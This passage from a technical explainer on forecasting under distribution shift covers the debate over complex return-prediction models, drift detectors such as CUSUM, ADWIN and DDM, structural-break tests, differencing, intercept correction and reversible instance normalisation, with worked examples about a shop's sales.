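| Predictors with scrambled shocks | 0.228 | 0.278 | 0.388 |

The first figure is lower than the original 0.30 because Nagel did not divide returns by their recent volatility, a step that can create some spurious predictability. Adding the simple rule as a benchmark reduced the random-features strategy's unexplained return on the actual data by about two thirds, and the remainder was no longer statistically significant.

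The result with scrambled predictors is strong evidence because the strategy kept almost all of its performance after losing most of the information it was supposed to use. The reversal test is harder to interpret. The artificial component's correlation is only about −0.15 between values one month apart and −0.19 between values two months apart, while a correlation estimated from 12 months has a standard error of about 0.29. No method could therefore have detected the reversals from one window. A method with no built-in preference would then have made no consistent bet in either direction, but the random-features strategy kept betting on momentum. Its loss was borderline significant, with a t-statistic of −1.8.

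Nagel also calculated how much a regression could learn in an ideal case, where it has the correct features and they are independent. From 12 observations, the regression can learn the true coefficients in only 12 directions out of thousands. With 12,000 features and the level of noise that Malamud and colleagues assume in their examples, the expected annual Sharpe ratio is 0.017. Even if returns contained no noise, it would be about 0.10, compared with the ratio of about 0.30 that Malamud and colleagues reported.

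### The answer, and what remains in dispute

In *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, Kelly and Malamud (2025) reply that the challenges have "little bearing on the theoretical arguments or empirical findings" of the original work. They distinguish *nominal* complexity, the number of parameters, from *effective* complexity, which accounts for the shrinkage implied by choosing the smallest coefficients. They also stress the limits to learning in small samples and argue for combining many models, which they call the virtue of ensemble complexity.

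Defenders of complex models have answered individual critics. Against Nagel, they report that the performance disappears when they replace the predictors with fake ones that have the same persistence and covariances but no relation to returns. They find it unsurprising that a model misses a pattern when someone changes the returns and leaves the predictors as they were. They also regard Nagel's simple rule as a distillation of the complex model, a compact description of what it does. Another critic, Daniel Buncic, found that simple models do as well if one averages the forecasts from many random draws before scoring them. The defenders answer that such an average is itself a complex model.

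The fake predictors of Kelly and Malamud differ from Nagel's only in that theirs have shocks of constant size, while his keep the original calm and volatile periods. The performance survives only when those periods are present, so it seems to come from the volatility of the predictors. Kelly and Malamud can count this volatility as information that the complex model uses. Nagel answers that the model would have used it in the same way whether or not it helped, and that it happened to help in this record. The distillation argument does not settle this disagreement, because a compact description of a rule cannot show whether the rule came from the returns or from the design of the method.

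Guo and colleagues tested the effect of leaving out the intercept, a choice both sides had discussed. Malamud and colleagues fitted their regression without one, which Kelly and Malamud defend as a way to keep the model from simply following momentum. When Guo and colleagues added an intercept and subtracted each feature's average, the ridgeless forecasts had slightly larger squared errors than the plain average of the last 12 returns, and the strategy's returns had a correlation of 0.86 with those of a strategy based on that average. When they chose the ridge penalty by cross-validation at each date, the penalty was the largest allowed in 48% of months, and the median effective degrees of freedom were 2.5 for a model with 12,000 features.

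They also split the record at 1975. Before then, investing in proportion to the 12-month average beat a constant investment in the market, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.52 against 0.46. Afterwards its ratio was 0.35, against 0.56 for the market, and the random features did no better. If momentum in the market index was real before 1975, it seems to have faded, and the complex model did not adapt to the change.

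None of this shows that complex models are useless for forecasting returns. Nagel expects a large, properly regularised model to outperform an arbitrarily small one when there are enough data. A forecast from a small sample may be weak even when there is a real signal, so *Limits To (Machine) Learning* (2025) uses the limit on learning to estimate a lower bound on how predictable returns truly are. Such a signal could matter for economic theory, but a forecaster with the same small sample still cannot use it.

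Complex models are easier to justify for pricing thousands of individual stocks, where each month supplies many observations. Nagel notes that models of this kind did better with 360 months of data than with 12, as one would expect if they were learning. Even in this setting, selecting features can work better than keeping them all. In *The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity* (2026), using 180 months of data, a method that selects few features had a higher Sharpe ratio than the ridgeless method, but only when there were more than 1,000 features per month of data.

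### Choosing the model and the window together

The favourable theory assumes a stable process. Kelly and Malamud acknowledge "likely non-stationarities in financial markets data" and call for research on models that can withstand structural breaks. Capponi and colleagues studied this problem by fitting three models each month to the returns of 17 US industry portfolios: a ridge regression on the latest 64 months, a *random forest* (an average of many decision trees) on the same months, and a random forest on the whole past. During each of the three recessions between 1990 and 2016, the ridge regression beat the random forest trained on the whole past in more than half of the industries.

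Their explanation is a bound on the error of a model fitted to the last $k$ periods. With high probability, and up to constants,

$$\text{excess error} \;\lesssim\; \text{misspecification} + \text{statistical uncertainty}(k) + \max_{\tau \text{ in window}} \mathrm{TV}(P_\tau, P_t).$$

The excess error is measured against the best possible forecast. The last term is the largest total variation distance between the present distribution and any in the window. A more complex model class reduces misspecification but raises statistical uncertainty. Lowering that uncertainty requires a longer window, which includes more outdated data. They prove that no estimator can avoid any of these three sources of error in the worst case. The bound assumes that periods are independent, as much of the theory does.

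In an example from their paper, the true rule at time $t$ is $c_t x + g\sin(2\pi x)$. The slope $c_t$ moves by $\eta$ at each step, and the sine is a fixed wave of height $g$. A linear model misses the wave, which costs about $g^2$, and its uncertainty shrinks like $1/k$. A flexible *kernel* model, which can fit smooth curves, captures the wave, but its uncertainty shrinks only like $k^{-2/3}$. For both, the drift costs about $k\eta$. The table sets all the hidden constants to 1 and the height of the wave to 0.1:

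| Drift per step $\eta$ | Best window, linear | Error, linear | Best window, kernel | Error, kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.21 | 12 | 0.31 |
| 0.0001 | 100 | 0.030 | 197 | 0.049 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000 | 0.012 | 3,121 | 0.008 |

The kernel model is closer to the truth at every rate of drift but forecasts better only when the drift is very slow. With the window fixed at 1,000 steps for both models, the kernel model's error at the slowest drift would be 0.011, barely better than the linear model's 0.012. With its own best window, the kernel model's error would be a third lower.

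To choose in practice, Capponi and colleagues fit many candidates, one for each combination of model type, penalty or other setting, and training window. They hold back a fifth of the trading days in each month for validation, then run a tournament:

1. Pick one of the remaining candidates at random and compare it with each of the others.
2. If none of the others beats it, it wins. Otherwise, keep only the candidates that beat it and return to step 1.

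Each comparison averages the difference between two candidates' squared errors over recent validation data, and an adaptive rule like Han and colleagues' chooses how far back to look. Both candidates are tested on the same months, so shocks that raise their errors equally largely cancel out. The expected number of comparisons grows only in proportion to the number of candidates. Capponi and colleagues prove that the winner does nearly as well as the best combination of model and window in hindsight, up to logarithmic factors and the error from limited or outdated validation data.

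In a test on US equity data from January 1990 to November 2016, with 129 predictors and models fitted to daily returns, the procedure had an out-of-sample $R^2$ of 0.049 against a forecast of zero. The best fixed-window benchmark had 0.043, so the reported gain is 14%. The monthly Sharpe ratio of a portfolio based on the forecasts rose from 0.30 to 0.33. The fixed-window benchmarks chose among the same candidate models and training windows each month, and differed from the procedure only in using a fixed amount of validation data. The 14% therefore measures the benefit of adapting the validation window. The benefit of choosing the model and training window together could be larger or smaller.

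The worst performer was a model that switches between two regimes, each with its own linear rule, and estimates the rules and the switching probabilities from the data. Its $R^2$ was −0.026 over the whole period and −0.441 in the 1990 recession. By June 1990 it had fewer than three years of daily returns, about 700 observations, to estimate two sets of 129 slopes. Capponi and colleagues give this shortage of data as one possible reason for its poor result in that recession. They attribute its weak overall performance to the restriction to a fixed linear rule within each regime.

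## Detecting a change from few observations

A *drift detector* monitors a stream of numbers and raises an alarm when their distribution seems to have changed. The adaptive windows described earlier also check for changes, but they return a window length instead of an alarm. After an alarm, the forecaster usually discards old data or refits the model. A detector can miss a change, catch it only after a long *detection delay*, or raise a *false alarm* when nothing has changed.

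### How the main detectors work

*CUSUM*, which the statistician Ewan Page introduced in 1954, adds up small deviations until their total is too large to be noise. To detect a rise above a known old mean $\mu_0$, it computes

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + y_t - \mu_0 - k)$$

and raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds a threshold $h$. The allowance $k$ is usually half the shift that the forecaster wants to detect, and it pulls the sum back towards zero while the mean stays the same. For the shop, $\mu_0$ is 100 and $k$ could be 10. A month with 118 sales then adds 8 to the sum, and a month with 105 subtracts 5. After the jump to 120, each month adds 10 on average. The related *Page-Hinkley test* accumulates deviations from the running average of the data, so the forecaster doesn't need to know the old mean. In both, as *FLAME* (2024) notes for Page-Hinkley, a higher threshold means fewer false alarms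 but more missed changes.

*ADWIN* (adaptive windowing), by Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà, keeps a window of recent values and tries many ways of splitting it into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ too much, it drops the older part. For values between 0 and 1, the basic version drops the older part when the difference exceeds

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\Big(\frac{1}{n_0}+\frac{1}{n_1}\Big)\ln\frac{4n}{\alpha}},$$

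where $n_0$ and $n_1$ are the lengths of the parts, $n$ is their sum and $\alpha$ limits the rate of false alarms. With 28 old months, 12 new ones and $\alpha = 0.05$, the threshold is 0.69. If the shop's sales have a range of 70 units, the two averages would have to differ by 49 units, so ADWIN would not notice the jump of 20. The threshold is so high because it makes no assumption about the shape of the noise.

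*DDM* (drift detection method) monitors how often a model is wrong. After $t$ predictions with an error rate of $p_t$, the standard deviation of that rate is $s_t = \sqrt{p_t(1-p_t)/t}$. As described in *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts* (2024), DDM raises an alarm when $p_t + s_t$ reaches the lowest error rate so far plus three times the lowest standard deviation. The rule assumes that a model's error rate falls or stays level as it learns, according to *Detecting Domain Shifts in Myoelectric Activations* (2025). If a model's error rate doubles from 10% to 20% after 1,000 predictions, DDM needs about 240 more to raise an alarm. If the change comes after 10,000 predictions, it needs about 640, because the average includes all the earlier predictions. DDM also needs each prediction to be either right or wrong, so a sales forecaster would first have to define a miss, such as an error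 of more than 15 units.

CUSUM, Page-Hinkley and ADWIN accept any stream of numbers, so they can monitor the inputs, the series itself or the forecast errors. Computing the errors requires outcomes, which may arrive late. In an experiment in Oda's *What Changed?* (2026), delaying the outcomes by 1,000 observations raised the detection delay for a change in the rule from 1,300 to 2,300 observations. Input monitors avoid the wait but cannot detect concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged. For example, temperatures stay the same when the café near the ice cream kiosk closes. Oda tested an input-only detector that trains a classifier to tell old inputs from recent ones. It detected an input shift within 1,000 observations but missed every change in the rule. The error monitors also raised alarms when only the inputs had changed and refitting was unnecessary.

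### How many observations a reliable alarm needs

Suppose the forecaster knows the old mean and the noise is independent with standard deviation $\sigma$. The average of the latest $n$ observations has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. A one-sided 5% test raises an alarm when this average is more than 1.645 standard errors above the old mean. For an 80% chance of an alarm, the true shift $\delta$ has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, which gives

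$$n = \Big(\frac{2.49\,\sigma}{\delta}\Big)^2 \approx \frac{6.2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

A shift of half a standard deviation therefore takes about 25 observations to detect, and a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation takes about 99. The shop's jump of two standard deviations takes only two. If neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is a third of the raw count, so the first two numbers rise to about 75 and 297. Collecting 297 monthly observations takes almost 25 years.

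These numbers are too low for most real series, because the forecaster also has to estimate the old mean. With 28 old months, as in the shop's record, detecting a shift of half a standard deviation takes about 212 new months instead of 25. With fewer than 25 old months, no amount of new data is enough, because new data doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the old mean. This is one reason general rules about sample size are unreliable. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) notes that 100 samples are enough to identify drift in some streams, while 10,000 are too few in others.

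A 5% test may also require more evidence than a forecaster needs. If the old mean is known and the level has shifted by half a standard deviation, the average of the new observations is a better forecast than the old mean once there are more than four of them. A forecaster who waits for a reliable alarm could use the worse forecast for another 20 steps. This comparison assumes, though, that the forecaster knows when the shift happened.

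### False alarms and delay

The 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single test, so a forecaster who runs an independent 5% test at every step will get a false alarm about once every 20 steps. In a year of monthly tests, the chance of at least one is 46%. Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer but lengthens the delay in detecting a real change. The table shows the average delay of two detectors for a shift of half a standard deviation, such as a rise of 5 units in the shop's sales. One tests each month's figure on its own. The other is a CUSUM with its allowance set for a shift of this size, and its figures come from an approximation by the statistician David Siegmund.

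| Average time between false alarms | Delay, each month tested alone | Delay, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 20 months | 8 months | 7 months |
| 100 months | 30 months | 15 months |
| 1,000 months | 208 months | 31 months |

CUSUM detects a change much faster than the monthly test when false alarms must be rare, because it combines evidence from many months. For the shop's actual jump of 20 units, a CUSUM with one false alarm per 1,000 months takes three to four months to detect the change, compared with seven for the monthly test. But the manager has to choose the allowance before knowing the size of the shift.

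Monitoring systems for machine-learning models often check many inputs every day, which makes false alarms more likely. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data with 14 inputs and no drift. One detector, the *population stability index*, is common in credit scoring. It sorts values into bins and measures how much the share in each bin has changed. With the usual threshold of 0.2 and 50 observations a day, it raised an alarm on all 30 days. The average number of alarm days fell to 29 with 100 observations a day, 12.2 with 150 and 1.6 with 200. With ten bins and 50 observations, sampling noise alone produces an average index of about 0.18, so the threshold is far too low for small batches. The other detectors raised few false alarms, but one, based on a distance called maximum mean discrepancy, also detected almost no real shifts.

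### Breaks too small to act on

Acting on a correctly detected change can make the forecast worse. As the earlier calculation for a single break showed, using all the data is better than using only the data after the break if the break is smaller than the standard error of its estimate. Standard tests only check whether there was a break. In *Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?*, Boot and Pick (2019) developed a test of whether modelling the break would reduce the expected squared error.

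They measure a break by its effect on the forecast, in units of the standard error of that effect. If the forecaster knows the break date, modeling the break and ignoring it give equally accurate forecasts when the break is 1, so their test uses 1 as its null hypothesis instead of 0. This raises the 5% critical value for the squared statistic from 3.84 to 7.00, which means the estimated break has to exceed 2.6 standard errors instead of 2.0.

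Usually the date has to be estimated as well, which makes the forecast from the later data less accurate and raises the bar further. For the standard test with an unknown date, by the econometrician Donald Andrews, the estimated break has to exceed about 3.0 standard errors. Boot and Pick's thresholds depend on when the break occurred:

| Date of the break in the sample | Smallest true break worth modelling | Estimated break needed at the 5% level |
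|---|---|---|
| After 15% | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| After 50% | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| After 85% | 1.2 | 3.4 |

An early break has to be larger because the test searches only the middle 70% of the sample. The test therefore tends to date an early break too late, and the forecaster discards useful data. It tends to date a late break too early, which leaves some old data in the window and reduces the variance.

The shop's jump came after 70% of the record and measures 5.8 standard errors. The test would almost certainly flag it, since its threshold at that point is about 3.7. A jump of 5 units would measure 1.45 standard errors, just below the 1.54 at which modelling a break starts to help, so the manager would do slightly better to average all 40 months. But if the manager knew the true date of the change, averaging the last 12 months would be better, with an expected squared error of 8.3 against 14.8 for all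 40, not counting next month's noise. Both thresholds are derived for large samples, so they are approximate for 40 months.

Boot and Pick applied both tests to 130 monthly US economic and financial series, with forecasts from 1970 to 2015 and estimation windows of 120 months. They used autoregressive models with one or six past values as inputs and tested for a break in the intercept. With one past value, Andrews' test found a break in 21.9% of the windows and theirs in 10.2%. With six, the shares were 11.4% and 3.7%. In the windows where at least one test found a break, following their test instead of Andrews' lowered the mean squared forecast error by 5.2% with one past value and 7.1% with six. The gain was largest for interest and exchange rates. For prices and stock-market series, their test found hardly any breaks worth modelling.

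The comparison shows that forecasters should act on fewer breaks than a standard test finds, but not how much they gain over always using the whole window. The test also loses power when the series is persistent. It was simulated with 120 observations and an early break two standard errors larger than the smallest one worth modelling. It detected the break 43% of the time without autocorrelation and 9% of the time when the autoregressive coefficient was 0.9.

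The same statistic can also set the weights of a combined forecast. If $W$ is the squared standardised break, the best weight on the full-sample forecast is $1/(1+W)$, and the forecast from the later data gets the rest. In theory, this combination beats using only the later data for nearly all break sizes and dates. For small breaks, the full-sample forecast is still better than both, because the estimated break date is unreliable.

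### Detectors compared on the same streams

Most recent comparisons of drift detectors use classification streams with thousands of observations. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) shows that the results depend strongly on the model whose errors the detector monitors. The table covers a synthetic stream with gradual drift and two models: naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, and a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that grows as data arrive. Detection delays and gaps between false alarms are averages, measured in observations.

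| Detector | Model monitored | Gap between false alarms | Delay | Drifts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | Naive Bayes | 9,728 | 518 | 40% |
| ADWIN | Hoeffding tree | 6,846 | 603 | 20% |
| CUSUM | Naive Bayes | 91,195 | 2,858 | 60% |
| CUSUM | Hoeffding tree | 70,801 | 975 | 40% |
| DDM | Naive Bayes | 238,456 | 2,689 | 70% |
| DDM | Hoeffding tree | 1,408 | 711 | 40% |

DDM raised the fewest false alarms with one of two models and the most with the other. In a comparison of ten detectors on 16 streams, no method was best on every measure. ADWIN was among the quickest and caught the most drifts, but it was prone to false alarms. DDM and Page-Hinkley raised fewer false alarms but reacted more slowly.

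Oda ran detectors on streams of 20,000 observations and found almost the opposite for DDM. At its default settings, DDM raised an alarm in 80% of the runs without drift, and no setting that Oda tried prevented false alarms. Page-Hinkley could avoid them only with a threshold so high that it missed every drift in the streams where the rule changed only slightly. ADWIN missed 60% of those drifts and took 56 to 5,320 observations to detect the rest. Oda's own method made no errors in 40 runs and detected drifts after 500 to 1,650 observations, but Oda also designed the benchmark.

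Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, added artificial drift to seven real data streams. For each stream, they tuned the detectors on the other six. Two less familiar detectors, SEED and STEPD, did best overall. Page-Hinkley was near the bottom in almost every setting, even after tuning. Most detectors were less accurate on gradual drift than on abrupt drift. A detector that monitors only the inputs ranked first when the experimenters scrambled the order of the input columns, but close to last when they changed the labels.

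These rankings are a weak guide for short time series. Cerqueira and colleagues shuffled each stream to remove any existing drift, which also removed the autocorrelation that makes a run of high values look like a change. The delays are also long compared with most economic records. Even ADWIN's delay of 518 observations would be 43 years of monthly data. Detection can be much faster when the change is large, as it is for the shop, but then a plot may show the change too.

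### Adapting after an alarm or all the time

A forecaster can keep the model fixed until a drift detector raises an alarm, or adapt continuously with a short window or a forgetting factor. Vaquet and Hinder (2026), in *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?*, tested whether alarms help models that already update after every observation. They generated 500 streams of each of four types, with 1,000 observations and one abrupt drift per stream, and reset the model at each alarm. When the drift was severe, as in a stream where the labels flipped, resetting reduced the error. When it was mild, even resetting at the exact time of the drift worked only about as well as never resetting. Runs with more false alarms had higher errors in 26 of 36 combinations of stream type, model and detector, and lower errors in only two. Some of this correlation may arise because a model's high error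 can trigger false alarms in detectors that monitor it.

On real streams, researchers usually don't know when the drift happened, so they often judge a detector by whether the model improves. Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026), in *The Window Dilemma*, argue that this is poor evidence of detection, because a detector that fires often also retrains the model often on recent data. On 11 real or partly real streams, they compared online models, including a forest that uses detectors to replace failing trees, with random forests retrained on a fixed schedule without a detector. When the online forest had to update on the same schedule, a random forest retrained on all past data was more accurate on 8 of the 11 streams. But the choice of model mattered more than the use of a detector. For the Hoeffding tree, resets triggered by DDM gave better median ranks than resets at fixed intervals, while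 for naive Bayes the fixed intervals did better.

Alarms can also help when retraining carries a high penalty. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) compared policies on 13 streams, penalising each for its errors and its retraining. Frequent retraining did best when the retraining penalty was low. A more cautious policy retrained only after an alarm, and only if enough outcomes were available and measured accuracy had dropped. At higher penalties, it beat periodic retraining, retraining after every alarm and never retraining, but only on four streams and within a limited range of penalties.

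For a short series, refitting usually takes little computation, so the choice depends mainly on how often the level changes. Suppose the shop's level jumps by 20 units every $N$ months. With a forgetting factor of 0.8, the squared bias after a jump adds up to about 1,110, and the variance adds 11.1 every month. With the CUSUM that raises one false alarm per 1,000 months, the squared bias adds up to about $3.4 \times 400 = 1{,}360$ before the alarm. The manager then averages only the months since the jump, and the variance of that average keeps falling. The two policies have about the same total squared error when $N$ is around 50 months. Continuous adaptation is better if jumps are more frequent, and the alarm is better if they are rarer. The shop's record contains only one jump, so the manager can't determine from it which policy to choose.

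## Transforming a series to remove shifts in level and scale

A drift detector takes time to raise an alarm, and the forecaster makes avoidable errors until it does. Some data transformations make a model insensitive to certain changes, so those changes don't have to be detected. The oldest is *differencing*, which replaces each value with its change from the previous one, $\Delta y_t = y_t - y_{t-1}$.

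### Differencing

If the shop's sales are a level plus noise, $y_t = \mu_t + \varepsilon_t$, their differences are

$$\Delta y_t = (\mu_t - \mu_{t-1}) + \varepsilon_t - \varepsilon_{t-1}.$$

A one-time jump in the level appears in only one difference. The simplest forecast from differenced data is the persistence forecast, which predicts a change of zero. This forecast was 20 units too low on average in month 29 and had no bias afterwards, while a model with its mean fixed at 100 was 20 units too low on average in every month from 29 on. However, differencing puts the noise of two months into each forecast error instead of one, which doubles the error's variance if the noise is independent.

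Suppose the manager knew the old mean of 100 and never revised it. From month 2 to month 40, the expected squared errors add up to 8,700 for the fixed-mean model and 8,200 for the persistence forecast. The persistence forecast's expected squared error is 100 higher in each of the 28 months up to and including the jump in month 29, and 300 lower in each of the 11 months after it. If the jump had been small enough or late enough, the persistence forecast would have had the larger total.

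Differencing leaves less noise when the noise is positively correlated, because neighbouring values share much of it. If the noise in consecutive months has correlation $\rho$, the variance of the difference is $2(1-\rho)$ times that of the noise. At $\rho = 0.5$, persistence has the same error variance as a forecast from the true mean, and at $\rho = 0.9$ its error variance is a fifth as large.

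A trend that bends needs a second round of differencing. Castle and Hendry, in *Seeing into the Future* (2019), show that one round turns a bend in a trend into a jump in level, and a second turns the jump into a single spike. Each round adds noise. If the noise in the series is independent, the forecast that repeats the latest change, $2y_T - y_{T-1}$, has an error variance six times that of the noise. The shop's jump would have biased two of these forecasts, making them on average 20 units too low for month 29 and 20 units too high for month 30.

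Castle and Hendry also warn that accurate forecasts of changes can hide poor forecasts of levels. If the forecast of every monthly change is half a unit too low, nobody will notice in noisy data, but after a year the forecast level will be 6 units too low.

### Intercept correction

Most regression models for time series predict a return to a fixed mean or trend. If the shop's manager fitted an AR(1) model with a mean of 100 and a $\rho$ of 0.5, then after a month with sales of 120, the model would forecast 110 for the next month and 105 for the month after. Castle and Hendry plot successive forecasts of US output that clearly show this flaw. At the start of the 2008 recession, the forecasts kept predicting a return to the old growth path, and the errors did not shrink until output had nearly reached its lowest point.

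An *intercept correction* repairs such a model without refitting it. The forecaster adds a recent forecast error to the model's intercept, which puts later forecasts "back on track", in Castle and Hendry's words. If the model is only a constant $\mu$, the corrected forecast is

$$\mu + (y_T - \mu) = y_T,$$

which is the persistence forecast again. The correction therefore has the same benefit and the same price as differencing. Michael Clements and David Hendry, who analysed it in 1996, showed that it can reduce bias but may increase the variance of the errors, as *postshock* (2026) summarises their result. Adding the average of the last four errors instead of the latest one reduces the variance but slows the adjustment. For the shop, the squared errors from month 29 to month 40 would add up to 2,250 instead of persistence's 2,800.

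The two methods give different forecasts when the model has inputs. After the café near the kiosk closed, the old rule $20 + 4x$ forecast 80 ice creams on a 15-degree day, but the kiosk sold 120 on average. With 40 added to the intercept, the rule correctly forecasts 160 for a 25-degree day, while persistence would forecast 120. But the correction assumes that only the intercept has changed. If sales per degree had risen instead, a correction learned on a cold day would be too small for a hot one.

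Hendry also proposed differencing only the part of a model that pulls forecasts back to the old mean. According to *Forecasting* (2020), a long review of the field, this can improve forecasts after a shift but again adds variance, and several such devices reduce to naive forecasts that are often hard to beat. In Castle and Hendry's one-step forecasts of UK output for 2008 to 2012, a robust device of this kind had much smaller bias and squared error than a conventional model. In their simulations, averaging an econometric model, a robust device and an AR(1) model was often close to the best choice.

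All these corrections can be made only after an error has occurred. *Who Saw It Coming?* (2026), on the failure of inflation forecasts in 2021, instead uses errors from an earlier episode. It fits a small model to data from before an inflation surge of the 1970s, records the model's errors from February 1978 to January 1979, and uses them to correct the forecasts for 2021. This method can correct a forecast before the first error, but the forecaster has to decide which past episode the present resembles.

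### Instance normalisation

Neural forecasters learn from many look-back windows, which may have very different levels. The traditional method, *global normalisation*, subtracts one mean from all the data and divides by one standard deviation, both computed from the training set. If the level later shifts, the model receives inputs unlike any in its training data.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Reversible Instance Normalization for Accurate Time-Series Forecasting against Distribution Shift*, proposed a method, RevIN, that uses each window's own statistics instead. For a window $x$ with mean $\mu_x$ and standard deviation $\sigma_x$, and a network $g$, it computes

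$$\tilde{x} = \alpha\,\frac{x - \mu_x}{\sigma_x} + \beta, \qquad \hat{y} = \sigma_x\,\frac{g(\tilde{x}) - \beta}{\alpha} + \mu_x.$$

The network receives only the shape of the window, and the last step restores the window's level and scale to the forecast. The model learns the constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in training and uses the same values for all windows. If the network always returned $\beta$, the forecast would be the average of the look-back window, so RevIN starts from a moving average and the network learns departures from it.

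The constants can be absorbed into the network, which leaves

$$f(x) = \sigma_x\, g\Big(\frac{x-\mu_x}{\sigma_x}\Big) + \mu_x.$$

Such a forecaster is *affine-equivariant*: for every $a > 0$ and every $b$, $f(ax+b) = a f(x) + b$. The proof takes three steps:

1. The window $ax + b$ has mean $a\mu_x + b$ and standard deviation $a\sigma_x$.
2. Its normalised version is $(ax + b - a\mu_x - b)/(a\sigma_x) = (x-\mu_x)/\sigma_x$, so the network receives the same input and returns the same output.
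3. Restoring level and scale gives $a\sigma_x\, g(\cdot) + a\mu_x + b = a f(x) + b$.

If the shop's last three months are 117, 124 and 119 instead of 97, 104 and 99, the forecast is 20 units higher. If the outcome is also 20 units higher, the error does not change. Multiplying the data by $a$ also multiplies the error by $a$.

The guarantee covers only changes that affect the window and the outcome equally. In month 29 the window came before the jump and the outcome came after it, and in months 30 and 31 the window contained both levels. A forecast equal to the three-month average would have been too low by 20 units in month 29, 13.3 in month 30 and 6.7 in month 31, and unbiased from month 32. Instance normalisation therefore recovers from a jump within one window length, while differencing recovers in one step and subtracting a fixed mean never does.

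Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization*, measured how much each part of RevIN contributes. They trained a transformer called PatchTST on three public datasets and tested it on dates and users absent from the training data. The table gives mean squared errors for inputs of 168 steps and forecasts of 24, with instance normalisation in its best-performing version:

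| Dataset | No normalisation | Global | Instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 61.16 | 23.55 | 0.59 |
| Solar | 2.74 | 2.35 | 1.30 |
| Traffic | 14.44 | 6.51 | 7.27 |

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ made almost no difference. Computing the training loss before restoring the level and scale helped, perhaps because series with small values then count as much as series with large ones. On the traffic data, instance normalisation did 12% to 18% worse than global normalisation at every input length and horizon. The levels of these series differ little between users and periods, and normalising each window made the training and test inputs less alike.

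### Severity and harm

Because an instance-normalised forecaster is equivariant to shifts in level, its error doesn't change when a series moves up by $b$, however large $b$ is. The Wasserstein-1 distance between the old and new values is $b$, so someone monitoring a deployed model could see a large drift in the data with no change in the error.

*Severe but Harmless* (Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye, 2026) tested whether measures of this kind identify harmful shifts in practice. It used Chronos-2 and TimesFM, two *time-series foundation models*, which are pretrained on very many series and can forecast a new one without refitting. Both normalise each input using its own statistics. In a check on Chronos-2, doubling the values in a real window exactly doubled the forecasts, and adding 1,000 to them changed the average error by 0.78%, which Bishi and colleagues attribute to rounding.

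In each of three road-sensor datasets, they compared weekdays with weekends, peak with off-peak hours, and one set of sensors with another. They measured the severity of each of the nine shifts with the Wasserstein-1 distance, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic (the largest gap between two cumulative distributions) and the difference in means. The table gives the Wasserstein-1 distance and the change in each model's mean absolute error. The distances are comparable only within a dataset, because the datasets use different units.

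| Dataset | Shift | Wasserstein-1 | Chronos-2 | TimesFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR-LA | Weekend | 4.3 | −1.5% | −4.5% |
| | Off-peak | 6.8 | −28.3% | −35.5% |
| | Other sensors | 5.5 | +18.7% | +20.6% |
| PEMS-BAY | Weekend | 4.2 | −51.4% | −48.1% |
| | Off-peak | 7.4 | −52.9% | −54.7% |
| | Other sensors | 3.5 | −19.9% | −20.1% |
| LargeST-SD | Weekend | 55.1 | +28.6% | +8.4% |
| | Off-peak | 142.2 | −33.7% | −35.2% |
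| | Other sensors | 92.6 | −26.1% | −25.7% |

The largest increase in error, 29%, occurred at the lowest distance in its dataset. The off-peak shifts had the highest distances and reduced the error everywhere. The rank correlation between the distance and the change in error was −0.47, with a p-value of 0.20. The other two measures were no better.

Part of this pattern arises because quiet traffic is easier to forecast by any method. When Bishi and colleagues measured each model's skill relative to a historical average, the correlation was 0.02. With only nine settings, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.7 to be statistically significant, so a moderate link remains possible. Equivariance also only partly explains why raw distances failed to predict the harm, because distances between the normalised windows, which remove level and scale, failed too. The study shows that these measures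 don't reliably warn of harm in such models, but it doesn't identify a better one.

The weekend failure occurred mostly on Saturdays, when Chronos-2's error rose by 67%, compared with 2% on Sundays. The models' input covered the previous 128 hours, which on a Saturday reach back only to the preceding Sunday or Monday. The likely explanation is that the input contained almost nothing but weekdays, whose daily pattern no longer applied, and rescaling cannot turn a weekday pattern into a Saturday one.

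Bishi and colleagues then tried to fix the failure with test-time adaptation, which makes small updates to a deployed model as data arrive. They attached an adapter to Chronos-2 and updated it by one gradient step on each input window. This reduced the loss by 13.1% on weekdays but raised it by 8.3% on weekends, when the mean absolute error rose from 26.14 to 27.80 vehicles per 15 minutes. Because the day of the week is known in advance, they could instead use Chronos-2 on weekdays and a historical average on weekends. This simple rule worked better, with a weekend error of 21.57.

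Training on data from the right regime mattered more than normalising each window. Graph WaveNet, a neural network that combines data from many sensors, had a weekend error of 15.35 when trained on a random subset that included weekends, and 29.27 when trained on the same number of weekday examples. Per-window normalisation reduced the weekday-only model's weekend error only to 27.85. It narrowed the gap between weekday and weekend errors from 43% to 26%, but the forecasts were no more accurate overall.

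### When level and scale carry information

Normalisation makes windows that differ only in level and scale identical, even if different outcomes follow them. Berthelier and colleagues illustrate this with a signal that cannot rise above a ceiling. Suppose the shop can stock at most 130 units a month. After sales of 100, 110 and 120, the next month's sales should be 130. After sales of 110, 120 and 130, they should also be 130, because the shop has reached its limit. Both windows normalise to −1, 0 and 1, so an instance-normalised model has to give forecasts exactly 10 units apart, and at least one of them misses by 5 or more.

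The same loss occurs if the competitor near the shop opens and closes repeatedly. Sales of 120 then signal that the competitor is closed and that sales may fall, but the normalised window no longer shows whether sales are high or low.

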